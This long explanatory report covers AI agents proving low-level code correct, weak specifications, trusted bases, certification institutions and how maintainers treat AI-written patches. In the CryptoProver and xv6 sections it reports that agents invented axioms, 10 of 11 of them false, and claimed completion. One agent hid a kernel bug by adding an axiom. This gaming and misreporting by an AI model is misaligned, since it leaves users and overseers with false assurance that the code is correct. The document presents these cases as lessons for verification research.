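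The library's developers had three people work on their own proof for five months. Sun, Fong and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the AI started with specifications and other material that people had prepared. But they expect AI to greatly reduce the human work.

CryptoProver also proved the correctness of a previously unverified Rust implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. The proof took 15 minutes and cost $4.14, after the researchers had turned the published standard into a formal specification. Both proofs establish that the code computes the right results, but they do not cover timing leaks.

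An early version of CryptoProver shows why the user should rely on the checker and not on the agent's report. The agent reported completing 97.1% of the proofs for curve25519-dalek. The researchers audited the work and found that 11 proofs rested on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the agent had made up. Ten of the 11 were false for some inputs. Another five proofs passed on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

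The agent's instructions had forbidden adding axioms and breaking proofs in other files, but nothing enforced those rules. A third rule, against changing the specifications, was checked automatically from the start and was never broken. The researchers then added automatic checks for the other two. For comparison, they gave the task to the same model without these checks or CryptoProver's other tools. After 7.4 hours and $1,117, the model reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. A user who can't read proofs can still ask for a check of the whole program and a list of every axiom it relies on, though judging the list takes some expertise.

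Correct code can still implement an insecure design, and proving that a design is secure is a separate task. *ShannonProver* (2026) found that AI agents can do a substantial part of this work, but their ability to divide a large proof into manageable steps depended heavily on the strength of the model, and experts still had to write the specification.

### A whole kernel

The most ambitious result for low-level code is in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify the 6,657 lines of C and assembly in the kernel of xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. They had not designed xv6 with proof in mind, and they changed very little of it apart from fixing bugs.

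Their main theorem implies, for example, that if someone types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. To prove this, the researchers and their agents had to account for almost everything beneath the command, since a use-after-free or a badly timed interrupt anywhere in the kernel could have produced other output. The proof covers several processors running at once, a disk that writes directly to memory, and power cuts at any moment. It also applies to the finished machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

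The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million of them and other tools generated the rest. Nobody has to read most of it, because the checker verifies it. Subscriptions for the agents cost less than $3,000, plus the rent for several computers. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, the project took little more than half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for the part of the seL4 proof that was specific to that kernel. The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware but, unlike seL4's, doesn't guarantee that every request to the kernel eventually finishes.

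The researchers' expertise was still essential. They typed more than 6,000 instructions, about 160,000 words, and found that the agents were poor at choosing useful abstractions. When working on the file system, for example, the agents described everything in terms of bytes on the disk. Their specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proof until Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them reason about files and directories. When the researchers asked an agent to prove a function correct that contained a bug, it did not notice the bug, altered the kernel and added an axiom that hid the problem.

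In two other projects from the summer of 2026, AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), they produced security software that runs directly on the hardware, and the cost of reaching this level of assurance fell roughly 20- to 40-fold. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a small group of agents for five weeks. They produced an application, a compiler and the design of a working processor, with proofs that no human reviewed. Hickey focused on the designs and the statements the agents had to prove, which a user without expertise would find hardest to judge.

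### Why drivers are harder than theorems

AI can now write research-level mathematical proofs that a computer checks. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote one about the equations of fluid flow. Li and Wang compared that proof with the program proofs in their benchmark.

Proving a driver correct differs from proving a mathematical theorem, whose statement stays the same once mathematicians have agreed on it. Someone first has to write down what the driver should do and how its device behaves, and both may change with the next kernel or chip. The proofs also differ, because a program's branches and loops create many cases to work through. Steps that split a problem into parts or separate cases made up 27.6% of the program proofs but only 11.8% of the mathematical one.

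Concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at the same time, makes this worse. One bug in xv6 could appear only if one process created and deleted a file while another, partway through deleting a different file, briefly held no lock. The system then lost one of its file records until the next reboot. The seL4 team avoided most of this difficulty by proving correct a kernel that ran on one processor core and rarely allowed interruptions. For xv6, the agents were effective only after the researchers had decided which lock protected which data.

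A proof about a driver also needs an accurate description of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a detailed official model of the processor, but they wrote the models of the disk and other devices themselves. They ran 77 tests on an emulator, a physical board and a simulated chip, and found 35 differences from their models. Their disk model, for example, handled requests in order, but the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them, so they had to revise the model and the driver's proof.

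The kernel had a similar problem. It had been tested only on an emulator that starts with one processor feature on, although the official specification says the feature starts off. On a chip that follows the specification, the kernel would have received signals it could not handle.

Most home users would have a much poorer description to work from. For the Wi-Fi chip in his laptop, Varankin had an agent write one from the source code of the Linux driver. A proof based on such a description would carry over any mistakes in it.

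The size of existing C code is another obstacle. All of xv6 is only about six times as long as the typical driver in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and Linux has thousands of drivers. A proof would also need a precondition and a postcondition for every function that a driver calls in the rest of the kernel, and most of these functions have only prose descriptions, or none. C is also harder to verify than Rust, whose rules limit which parts of a program can change the same memory. The tool behind *AUTOSPEC* relies on those rules to keep its translations simple. With C, whoever writes the proof has to establish such limits separately.

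Finally, a proof applies to one version of the code, so every change to the code means checking the proof again and often repairing it. This used to take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a feature that changed less than 5% of the kernel's code, updating the proof took about a person-year. With agents, most of these repairs now take little time or human effort. The xv6 project updated its proof for a new version of the code 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of an agent's time and two instructions from the researchers.

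The slowest update took 12.2 hours. The kernel had gained a new check, so the specification had to change along with the proof. An agent can repair a proof by itself, but somebody still has to decide whether a changed specification describes what the user wants.

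## What can a correct proof leave out?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it does not cover anything the specification omits. Somebody must still be able to judge whether the specification describes what the user needs, even though they no longer have to judge whether the code is right. AI models have often written specifications that a faulty program could also satisfy. In an October 2026 study of older models, only 42% of the AI-written specifications with a valid proof also passed three checks of their meaning.

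### An encryption program that encrypts nothing

Suppose a user asks an agent to encrypt the commands that a phone sends to a smart lock, and to prove that the program works. One requirement takes no expertise: decrypting an encrypted command must give the command back. If *E* encrypts and *D* decrypts, then for every key *k* and message *m*,

*D*(*k*, *E*(*k*, *m*)) = *m*.

A program that leaves every message unchanged meets this requirement. Both functions return the message they receive, so the proof takes one line. The checker accepts the proof, but the phone sends OPEN unchanged, so anyone nearby can read it.

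Each added requirement rules out some bad programs but still allows others. Every program in this table also meets the original requirement.

| Added requirement | A program that meets it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted message differs from the original | Flips every bit | Flip the bits back |
| The result depends on the key | Combines the message with the key by ⊕ | Compare two messages, as with a repeated nonce |
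| An eavesdropper learns nothing except the message's length | Combines the message with a new secret stream each time | Alter the message on its way |
| The lock rejects altered messages | Adds a tag that only someone with the key can compute | Record a command and send it again later |

Requiring the encrypted message to differ from the original is also a mistake, because it rules out some good ciphers. For example, a cipher that combines a one-byte message with an unpredictable byte will leave the message unchanged about one time in 256.

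The requirement about eavesdroppers is the hardest to write. Cryptographers usually define it as a game. An attacker picks two messages of the same length, the program encrypts one at random, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker may also ask for encryptions of any messages, including those two. The program is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than chance. If the program always encrypts OPEN in the same way, the attacker can ask for an encryption of OPEN and compare it with the one being guessed, so a secure program has to vary its output each time it encrypts the same message.

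This definition covers every possible attacker and involves probabilities, so it does not fit into an ordinary postcondition about one run of a function. Proofs that the ciphers people use in practice meet the definition also assume that certain calculations are hard to break, which nobody has proved.

Tampering is a separate problem. In the earlier example, the phone sent SHUT as C9 74 B4 53. An attacker who knows that the command is SHUT can change it without the key by combining those bytes with 1C 18 10 1A, which is OPEN ⊕ SHUT. The result is D5 6C A4 49, which the lock decrypts as OPEN. To stop someone from replaying an old command, the lock also has to keep a record of the messages it has accepted, even after the owner changes its battery.

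An expert would avoid much of this work by requiring the program to compute a published cipher such as AES-GCM exactly. The user would still need to know which cipher to ask for, and the calling program would have to supply fresh nonces and reject old commands. Sun and colleagues, who used AI to verify the curve25519-dalek library, call writing the requirements "the last major human task".

### Specifications that are too weak, too strict or empty

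*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple search to illustrate four ways a specification can be wrong. The program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the first position of that number, or −1 if it is absent. Positions start at 0, so in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 the right answer for 20 is 1.

| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | The proof does not cover lists with repeated numbers, such as this one |
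| The precondition allows unsorted lists | A correct program may fail the check, because it relies on the order |
| The postcondition never allows −1 | A correct program fails the check |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds the number | A program that returns 3 passes |

An overly narrow precondition or an overly loose postcondition is more dangerous than a specification error that makes a correct program fail the check, because the proof succeeds and the user doesn't learn that anything is wrong. In the extreme case, no input meets the precondition or every output meets the postcondition, so any program satisfies the specification.

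### Testing the specifications that models write

Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 problems from the contest website Codeforces and asked for a specification of each. They turned every specification into a program that accepts or rejects an example, then ran the program on about 230 examples per problem. Many of these were "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's solutions. A specification passed only if its program classified every example correctly.

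Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three models with downloadable weights succeeded on 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because they had trouble with the specification language itself. Newer models have replaced the leading three and would probably do better. But contest problems come with careful descriptions of the input and output, which a home user's request for a driver usually lacks.

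Models can write correct code and still get the specification wrong. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. When they asked it for an ordinary Python program instead, it solved 153 of them.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, tested specifications that already had a valid proof. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote specifications and proofs for 762 small programming tasks. The Verus checker accepted 7,081 results that the researchers could evaluate. They put each specification through three further checks:

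| Check | How it works | Accepted results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | Verus tries to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true | 104 (1.5%) |
| Examples | The specification must accept correct examples and reject incorrect ones | 1,672 (23.6%) |
| Comparison | Verus compares the specification with an existing reference | 3,765 (53.2%) |

For the comparison, let *P* and *Q* be the new precondition and postcondition, and *P*₀ and *Q*₀ those of the reference. With ⇒ meaning "implies", Verus tries to prove

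*P*₀ ⇒ *P* and *Q* ⇒ *Q*₀,

*P* ⇒ *P*₀ and *Q*₀ ⇒ *Q*.

If both statements on the upper line hold, the new specification covers every input the reference covers and allows no output that the reference forbids. If the lower line holds too, the two specifications are equivalent.

In one task, the program had to return the shortest list from a collection. The AI's specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be one of the lists in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still have a valid proof.

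Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed all three checks. Some of the others may be correct, because Verus sometimes fails to prove a true statement, and more than half of the flagged results had no other evidence against them. About 24% of the accepted results failed a concrete example or were provably empty.

The references were also unreliable. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36 of them. One reference, for a program that finds the smallest number in a list, did not require the answer to be in the list.

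*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that detects weak specifications without a reference. The tool makes small changes to a program and keeps the versions that still satisfy the specification. If one of these versions gives a different result from the original on the same valid input, the specification is weak because it allows more than one answer.

One program in their collection calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The tool produced another program that always answers 0, which also meets the specification. When the tool ran both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original answered 462 and the new one answered 0.

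To show that a specification is strong, the tool asks Dafny to prove that the specification allows only one answer. For every valid input *x* and any two outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂, this means

*Q*(*x*, *y*₁) and *Q*(*x*, *y*₂) ⇒ *y*₁ = *y*₂.

Of the 3,910 specifications in the collection, 3,323 (85%) were weak. Many came from AI models, and all belonged to programs that Dafny had accepted. Some weak specifications are reasonable. For example, a file system may store a file in any free space, so its specification should leave that choice open. A strong specification can still require the wrong answer. The method does not apply to programs with random outputs, such as one that generates encryption keys.

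### The trusted base

Even with a perfect specification, a proof depends on its trusted base. For a driver, this includes the model of the device and any part of the kernel that nobody has proved correct. An error in either can make the driver fail even though its proof is valid.

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). Their abstract, quoted in Jones's *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), reports 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or caused wrong results. The bugs arose because the proved code relied on assumptions that did not hold. MIT's lecture notes on the Fonseca paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, give the operating system that sends the packets as an example of an unproved part.

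One of the three systems, IronFleet, carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. According to Silva and colleagues, Fonseca's team disabled the code that filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered system still passed verification. In a bank's software, a change like that could make a payment go through twice if the request were repeated.

The verified C compiler CompCert had errors too. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) describes three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. In CompCert, these errors came from the unproved parts. One involved its model of the PowerPC processor. Silva and colleagues explain that the model placed no limit on the size of a number stored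 inside an instruction, although a real instruction has only fixed room for it.

An AI agent can also enlarge the trusted base during a proof, as Sun and colleagues found when their agent invented axioms. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found a similar problem in AI-assisted proofs of related Rust programs. Some specifications were too weak, but "assume" statements, which tell the checker to accept a claim without proof, hid this, and Verus still reported the programs as verified.

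### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026, a public argument began over libcrux, a Rust cryptography library from the formal verification company Cryspen. Symbolic Software, which sells security services, had publicly reported several flaws in libcrux and related libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a later paper from the firm, counts 13 flaws, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs.

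The flaws in unproved code could be serious. In one related library, the counter used to build nonces returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the nonces would repeat. Another flaw caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes an error in the specification of ML-KEM. One step converts a *d*-bit number *y* to 3,329 × *y* / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program can add half the divisor, divide, and drop the remainder. When *d* is 1, the divisor is 2, so the program should add 1. The specification added 1,664, which is correct for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3,329.

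| Secret bit | Correct result | Result under the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1) / 2 → 0 | (0 + 1,664) / 2 → 832 |
| 1 | (3,329 + 1) / 2 → 1,665 | (3,329 + 1,664) / 2 → 2,496 |

The Rust code gave correct results, so this error did not harm users. A full proof attempt would have exposed the mismatch, but according to Symbolic Software, the project's settings made the checker accept that part without proof. Another proof relied on the false claim that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit. The settings also made the checker skip that proof, although the documentation listed the file as fully verified.

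In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied to the first set of findings on Cryspen's behalf. He wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, that the known bugs were in unproved parts, and that the documentation set out which parts had proofs. Symbolic Software published the specification errors in response to his post, so the post does not address them. It also accused Cryspen of blocking its account and ignoring the worst flaws. Symbolic Software is hardly neutral, but it printed the faulty lines beside the corrections, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that Cryspen fixed two more flaws in March, one of which had made a required check on digital signatures ineffective.

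### The case for proofs

In most of these cases, the parts with completed proofs held up well. Faria (2017), replying to Jones, quotes Fonseca's team as finding no bugs in the distributed systems' proved protocols in more than eight months of work that included searching for them. According to *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a development version of CompCert was the only compiler for which Csmith had found no wrong machine code by early 2011, after about six years of processor time.

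Bhargavan gives similar evidence from the cryptographic library HACL*, which contains 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly, plus 1,800 lines of unproved C that support them. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Bugs in the unproved C were more common. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on much less code.

A failed proof can also reveal a bug that ordinary tests miss. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a function that produces random-looking bytes for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The function worked when a program requested all the bytes at once, but it could overwrite some bytes it had just produced if the program requested them in several pieces. The AI agent working on the proof could not complete it for that case, and it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

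These successes depended on specifications that experts had usually spent a long time developing, so the successes are weaker evidence about a specification that an agent writes in a few minutes for someone who cannot judge it.

### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

A specification is usually shorter than the code, which should make it easier to review, but the difference in length varies by type of program. In Li and Wang's benchmark, the specifications averaged 87 lines and the Rust programs 171. For the cryptographic programs, the averages were 38 and 109. For one group of numerical programs, the specifications were nearly twice as long as the code.

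Specifications can also be hard to judge, even for trained people. In one of the collections that Silva and colleagues examined, human annotators had labelled about 185 specifications as strong, but 19 of these turned out to be weak. In *KaPilot* (2026), two researchers, each with five years' experience in formal verification, spent more than 30 hours in total judging AI-written specifications for Rust functions. The researchers had correct specifications for comparison, which a home user would not have.

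Users without this training could judge examples instead. An agent could tell the owner of the ladder program that another program meeting the same specification returns 0 instead of 462, and ask whether that is acceptable. Someone setting up a router could answer "Should a guest's phone be able to open this file?" without reading any formal language.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that good examples can reveal many mistakes in specifications. When the researchers deliberately altered specifications, their examples revealed 391 of 394 changes that wrongly excluded some inputs and 334 of 415 that allowed extra outputs. But the researchers already knew the right answer to every example and did not test whether ordinary users could supply those answers.

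A plain-language summary would be easier to read, but the user would have to trust whoever wrote it. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' study, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong. A model that overlooks a missing requirement may leave it out of the summary too.

Examples are least useful for properties that nobody can see in the output. The lock's owner would probably notice if OPEN were still OPEN after encryption. But the program that flips every bit turns OPEN into B0 AF BA B1, which looks as scrambled to the owner as a secure cipher's output.

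## Can an outside expert review the code on the user's behalf?

An expert could read a typical Linux driver in about six hours but would probably miss many of its faults in one reading. The institutions that approve low-level code today serve companies and shared projects, not people at home, and they leave the supplier responsible for any faults they miss.

In expert escrow, a third party holds code back from use until an independent expert has reviewed and approved it. In source-code escrow, an older service, a software supplier deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The third party may check that the code compiles, but does not normally judge whether it is safe.

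Nobody appears to have published a proposal for expert escrow, under this or another name, for people who have AI write their drivers. But several institutions already provide parts of such a service.

### Four institutions that approve low-level code

| Institution | What the approver examines | Who pays | Usual time | Who is responsible for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux maintainers | The source code of each change | Mostly the reviewers' employers | Weeks, often over several rounds | Nobody is legally liable under the licence |
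| Microsoft driver signing | Results of tests that the vendor ran | The vendor | Days or weeks for the full tests | The vendor |
| FIPS 140-3 (cryptography) | Algorithms, key handling, documents and some source code | The vendor | Often more than a year | The vendor |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | Requirements, code, tests and the links between them | The manufacturer | Years, alongside development | The manufacturer |

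Linux maintainers read the code itself, and they do it for free. According to the kernel's guide to submitting patches, contributors should expect comments within two or three weeks. Maintainers can miss errors, as they did when they accepted the faulty conversion of the four status-light drivers. They also can't stop anyone from running a driver that no maintainer has seen.

Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* describes how Windows can block drivers that lack Microsoft's certification, apart from a list of older ones. Windows first monitors which drivers a computer loads, then starts blocking after 100 hours of use and three restarts without a violation. The owner can't make an exception for a single driver. To get certification, a publisher needs a special signing certificate, which certificate companies generally issue to registered organisations, not private individuals.

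Microsoft signs drivers without reading their source code, so the signing process does not give someone with an AI-written driver an expert review. The vendor runs automated tests and submits the results with the compiled driver. According to Microsoft's *Driver signing offerings*, the tests cover reliability, security, power use and performance.

Microsoft also offers a faster route, attestation signing, though now for testing purposes only. The vendor affirms that it has completely tested the driver but does not have to supply any results, according to Microsoft's *IHV Attested Signing Service*. The signature typically arrives about ten minutes later, according to billauer.co.il's *Attestation signing of Windows device driver*. Microsoft's *Support policy for third-party, kernel-level software* gives no warranty for other firms' products and holds the vendor ultimately responsible for its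 driver.

### A certified driver that crashed millions of computers

The security company CrowdStrike sells a Windows program that includes a kernel driver. Microsoft certifies each new version, and CrowdStrike's own tests include fuzzing and deliberately induced faults. But in July 2024 the driver crashed more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024).

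CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version released that February. The driver compares activity on the computer with detection rules, which CrowdStrike sends out separately. The definition of a new kind of rule listed 21 inputs, but the driver's code supplied only 20. Every rule used in the tests accepted any value for the 21st input, so the driver never had to read it.

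On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st input. The driver tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached memory it was not allowed to read, and crashed Windows. A separate program had checked the rule before its release, but that program was also written for 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike's driver already lacked a check on the length of its list when it passed certification, although SecurityWeek blamed the new rule rather than the driver itself. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms that the error was an out-of-bounds read in the driver. The certification tests used the rules available at the time, and later rules needed no new certification because they count as data rather than code.

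A reviewer reading the source could have asked what would happen if the two numbers differed. Afterwards, CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review the code, which suggests the company saw some value in having people read the code as well as test it.

### Cryptographic modules and aircraft

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, such as a library or a security chip. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to examine the module, and a programme run by the US and Canadian governments reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. The certificate covers particular versions of the module in particular settings, but not the program that calls it, which could still write the user's key into a log file.

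Certified modules have had serious flaws. In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues showed that a library from the chip maker Infineon generated RSA keys with a recognisable pattern. For some key lengths, an attacker who had only the public key could feasibly work out the private one. Chips with this library had passed FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. The flaw affected several products, including about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

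DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts programs into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. At the strictest level the developer has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence", which means that someone other than the person who did the work must check it. The checker may work for the same company. Aviation authorities, or people they appoint, then examine the evidence.

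Even so, in 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous operation. A counter in the units that control the generators would overflow, and all the units would shut down at once. The figure fits a counter of hundredths of a second that can go no higher than 2³¹:

2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 248.6 days.

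Authorities had certified the aircraft in 2011, under the previous edition of the standard. A reviewer who noticed the counter's size could have done this sum in a minute, but an ordinary test would have had to run for eight months.

The Boeing 737 MAX's software had flawed requirements. One of its flight-control functions could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software largely met its requirements, so to prevent the crashes, someone had to question those requirements rather than just compare the code with them.

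Boeing paid compensation, but the FAA has strong protection against such claims. In a 1984 case involving Varig Airlines, the US Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue the government for negligence in the agency's certification checks. A home user who hires an expert could ask for more than these institutions give, such as a contract that makes the expert pay for missed faults, but the expert would probably charge much more for that or refuse.

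### How maintainers treat AI-written code

A user could also try to get a free review by offering the driver to an open-source project, but the projects' rules make this difficult. Linux maintainers agreed at a 2025 meeting that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and Linux later adopted its policy on AI assistants with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

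Linux kernel contributors have to name the tools they used, and if most of the code came from a few prompts, the kernel documentation asks for the prompts too. A maintainer may then treat the code like any other, test it more thoroughly, give it lower priority than human-written work or reject it. Maintainers may also ask the submitter to explain the code, which the user of an AI-written driver usually can't do.

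Kernel developers argued for this kind of accountability while the policy was still under discussion. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, quotes Al Viro as saying that for any patch "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". David Hildenbrand feared that contributors would pass his questions on to the AI.

Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, later described a newcomer who submitted many machine-generated pages about memory management. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no reply.

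The "drivers/staging" part of Linux holds drivers that still need cleaning up, and newcomers learn kernel development by working on them. In July 2026, in the mailing-list thread *staging* (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, told the author of a 61-patch clean-up of one of these drivers that the patches should have disclosed the use of AI. In August he set a stricter rule for "drivers/staging".

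Under the new rule, he rejects all AI-generated patches there except security fixes. For those, the submitter must have tested the fix on the hardware the driver controls and must describe the test. Kroah-Hartman repeats both conditions in his own summary on social media (gregkh, 2026).

Linux Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* quotes his reason for the caution. AI is very good at finding suspected security problems in the kernel, he wrote, but "at least 1/3" of its results are wrong or harmful. If an AI reports 30 problems, a maintainer should expect at least ten bad reports and has to investigate all 30 to find them. The figure is one maintainer's estimate and concerns problems AI found in existing code, so it does not measure how often AI-written drivers are faulty.

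A home user could meet the hardware condition more easily than many contributors, because the user owns the device. Showing that the fix removes a real vulnerability is harder.

The BSD projects take different positions. Since May 2024, NetBSD has presumed AI-generated code to be "tainted", meaning that its licence or origin is in doubt, and developers may not add it without prior written approval from the project's core group. Under an older rule, they may commit only code they are familiar with. OpenBSD also refused the ext4 driver because of copyright concerns. In an April 2026 discussion hosted by NYC*BUG (2026), a New York user group, FreeBSD developer Warner Losh favoured accepting AI-generated code as long as the developer can explain every line and takes responsibility for all of it.

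An expert could satisfy Losh's condition on the user's behalf by studying the driver and submitting it under their own name. Questions and bug reports would then go to the expert, which is a much larger commitment than a single review.

### The hours a review takes

Reading code carefully is slow. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied programmers who reviewed their own work on training exercises. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects. The table applies that speed to the code described in earlier sections and calculates the cost at an illustrative rate of $150 an hour.

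| Code | Lines | Hours for one reviewer | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical Linux driver | 1,100 | 5.5 | $825 |
| xv6, a teaching kernel | 6,657 | 33 | $5,000 |
| Ginux, an AI-written kernel | 139,000 | 695 | $104,000 |

Expert review of a single driver is affordable, at least for a business. Reviewing the Ginux code that AI wrote in 11 days would take one person more than 17 full working weeks and cost about 13 times as much as the model did.

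The figures for low-level code could well be higher, because the programmers in the study were reading small programs they had written themselves. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar Wi-Fi driver also has to read the chip's documentation, if there is any, and learn how the driver must work with the rest of the kernel. AI may shorten the review. Developers in a Linux Foundation survey said it cut their review time by more than 40%, although the savings shrank on harder tasks. A 40% reduction would bring the review time down to 3.3 hours for the driver and 417 hours for Ginux.

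A single review also misses some faults. If a driver has ten faults and the reviewer finds 60% of them, four remain. A second expert would find some of those but would take another 5.5 hours, and the agent's repairs would need review too.

### Are there enough reviewers?

Many of the people best able to review a driver already have more work than they can handle. DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, had about 300 proposed changes open in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain it, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that one account submitted 12 changes in under three hours. At half an hour each, a maintainer would need six hours to review them.

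Lamb used to think that anyone who made the effort to write a change deserved a careful review. He abandoned that approach when most new changes seemed to come from short prompts, with little or no human checking. Much of the AI-generated code he still sees is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom rather than its cause.

Maintainers of other projects report the same pressure. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes the Linux Foundation's survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. In projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and burnout was their main worry. The estimate groups low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, which may be good, so it is better evidence of workload than of quality.

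Linux kernel networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches handled for one release were low-priority work driven by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. In November, Lorenzo Stoakes stepped back from reviewing the kernel's memory-management code because of the volume of poor AI patches and the shortage of reviewers (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*).

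The pressure may be easing in places. That same month, Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs that the worst of the flood had passed, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). In 2025, the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, complained that worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming it. By April 2026 it was getting more and more good reports, almost all made with AI's help, according to Zorz. Three in four maintainers in the survey now use AI to help check submissions. Such tools can also add work. The kernel's review bot, Sashiko, finds real bugs but also reports some that don't exist (Tabba, 2026, *Citation Needed*).

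A user who pays for a review can skip these queues. But few people know both the kernel and a particular kind of chip, and an expert who spends a day on a private driver has one less day for the drivers that everyone shares.

### What the law asks of whoever ships the code

People who run an AI-written driver on their own router have few legal duties as its authors, but that changes if they sell the router. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU. It treats whoever markets a product under their own name as the manufacturer, even if somebody else designed it. A small company selling a smart lock is therefore responsible for the lock's firmware, whether an employee or an AI agent wrote it.

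The Act as adopted sets two main dates for manufacturers:

| From | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using, and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Assess the risks, sell no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep technical documentation, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years |

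The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. Breaking the main requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, and that probably includes hobby projects such as Varankin's driver.

The Act lets manufacturers of most products assess their own compliance. Routers, operating systems and smart locks belong to a stricter category, and their manufacturers need an outside assessor unless they fully apply recognised European standards for the requirements. The Act therefore does not guarantee that an independent expert has read a lock's firmware.

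A separate EU directive on product liability applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. People who suffer injury or certain other kinds of damage must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. An expert's report could help a manufacturer find defects before a sale, but it would not remove the manufacturer's liability to the customer.

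### When an expert is worth paying for

Hiring an expert is most worthwhile before any code exists. A short conversation costs far less than a review of thousands of lines, and in it the expert could point out that Linux already has a suitable driver, or ask a lock maker what should happen when the battery dies. The 737 MAX shows how much can depend on such design decisions.

An expert can also refuse to approve the code. An agent asked for an encryption protocol will usually try to write one, but a cryptographer may insist on an existing protocol. This protects the user only if the expert is independent of whoever wants the code released. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that test their cryptographic modules, which gives the laboratories some reason to be lenient. A user who hires a reviewer directly has less of this problem, but can't easily tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

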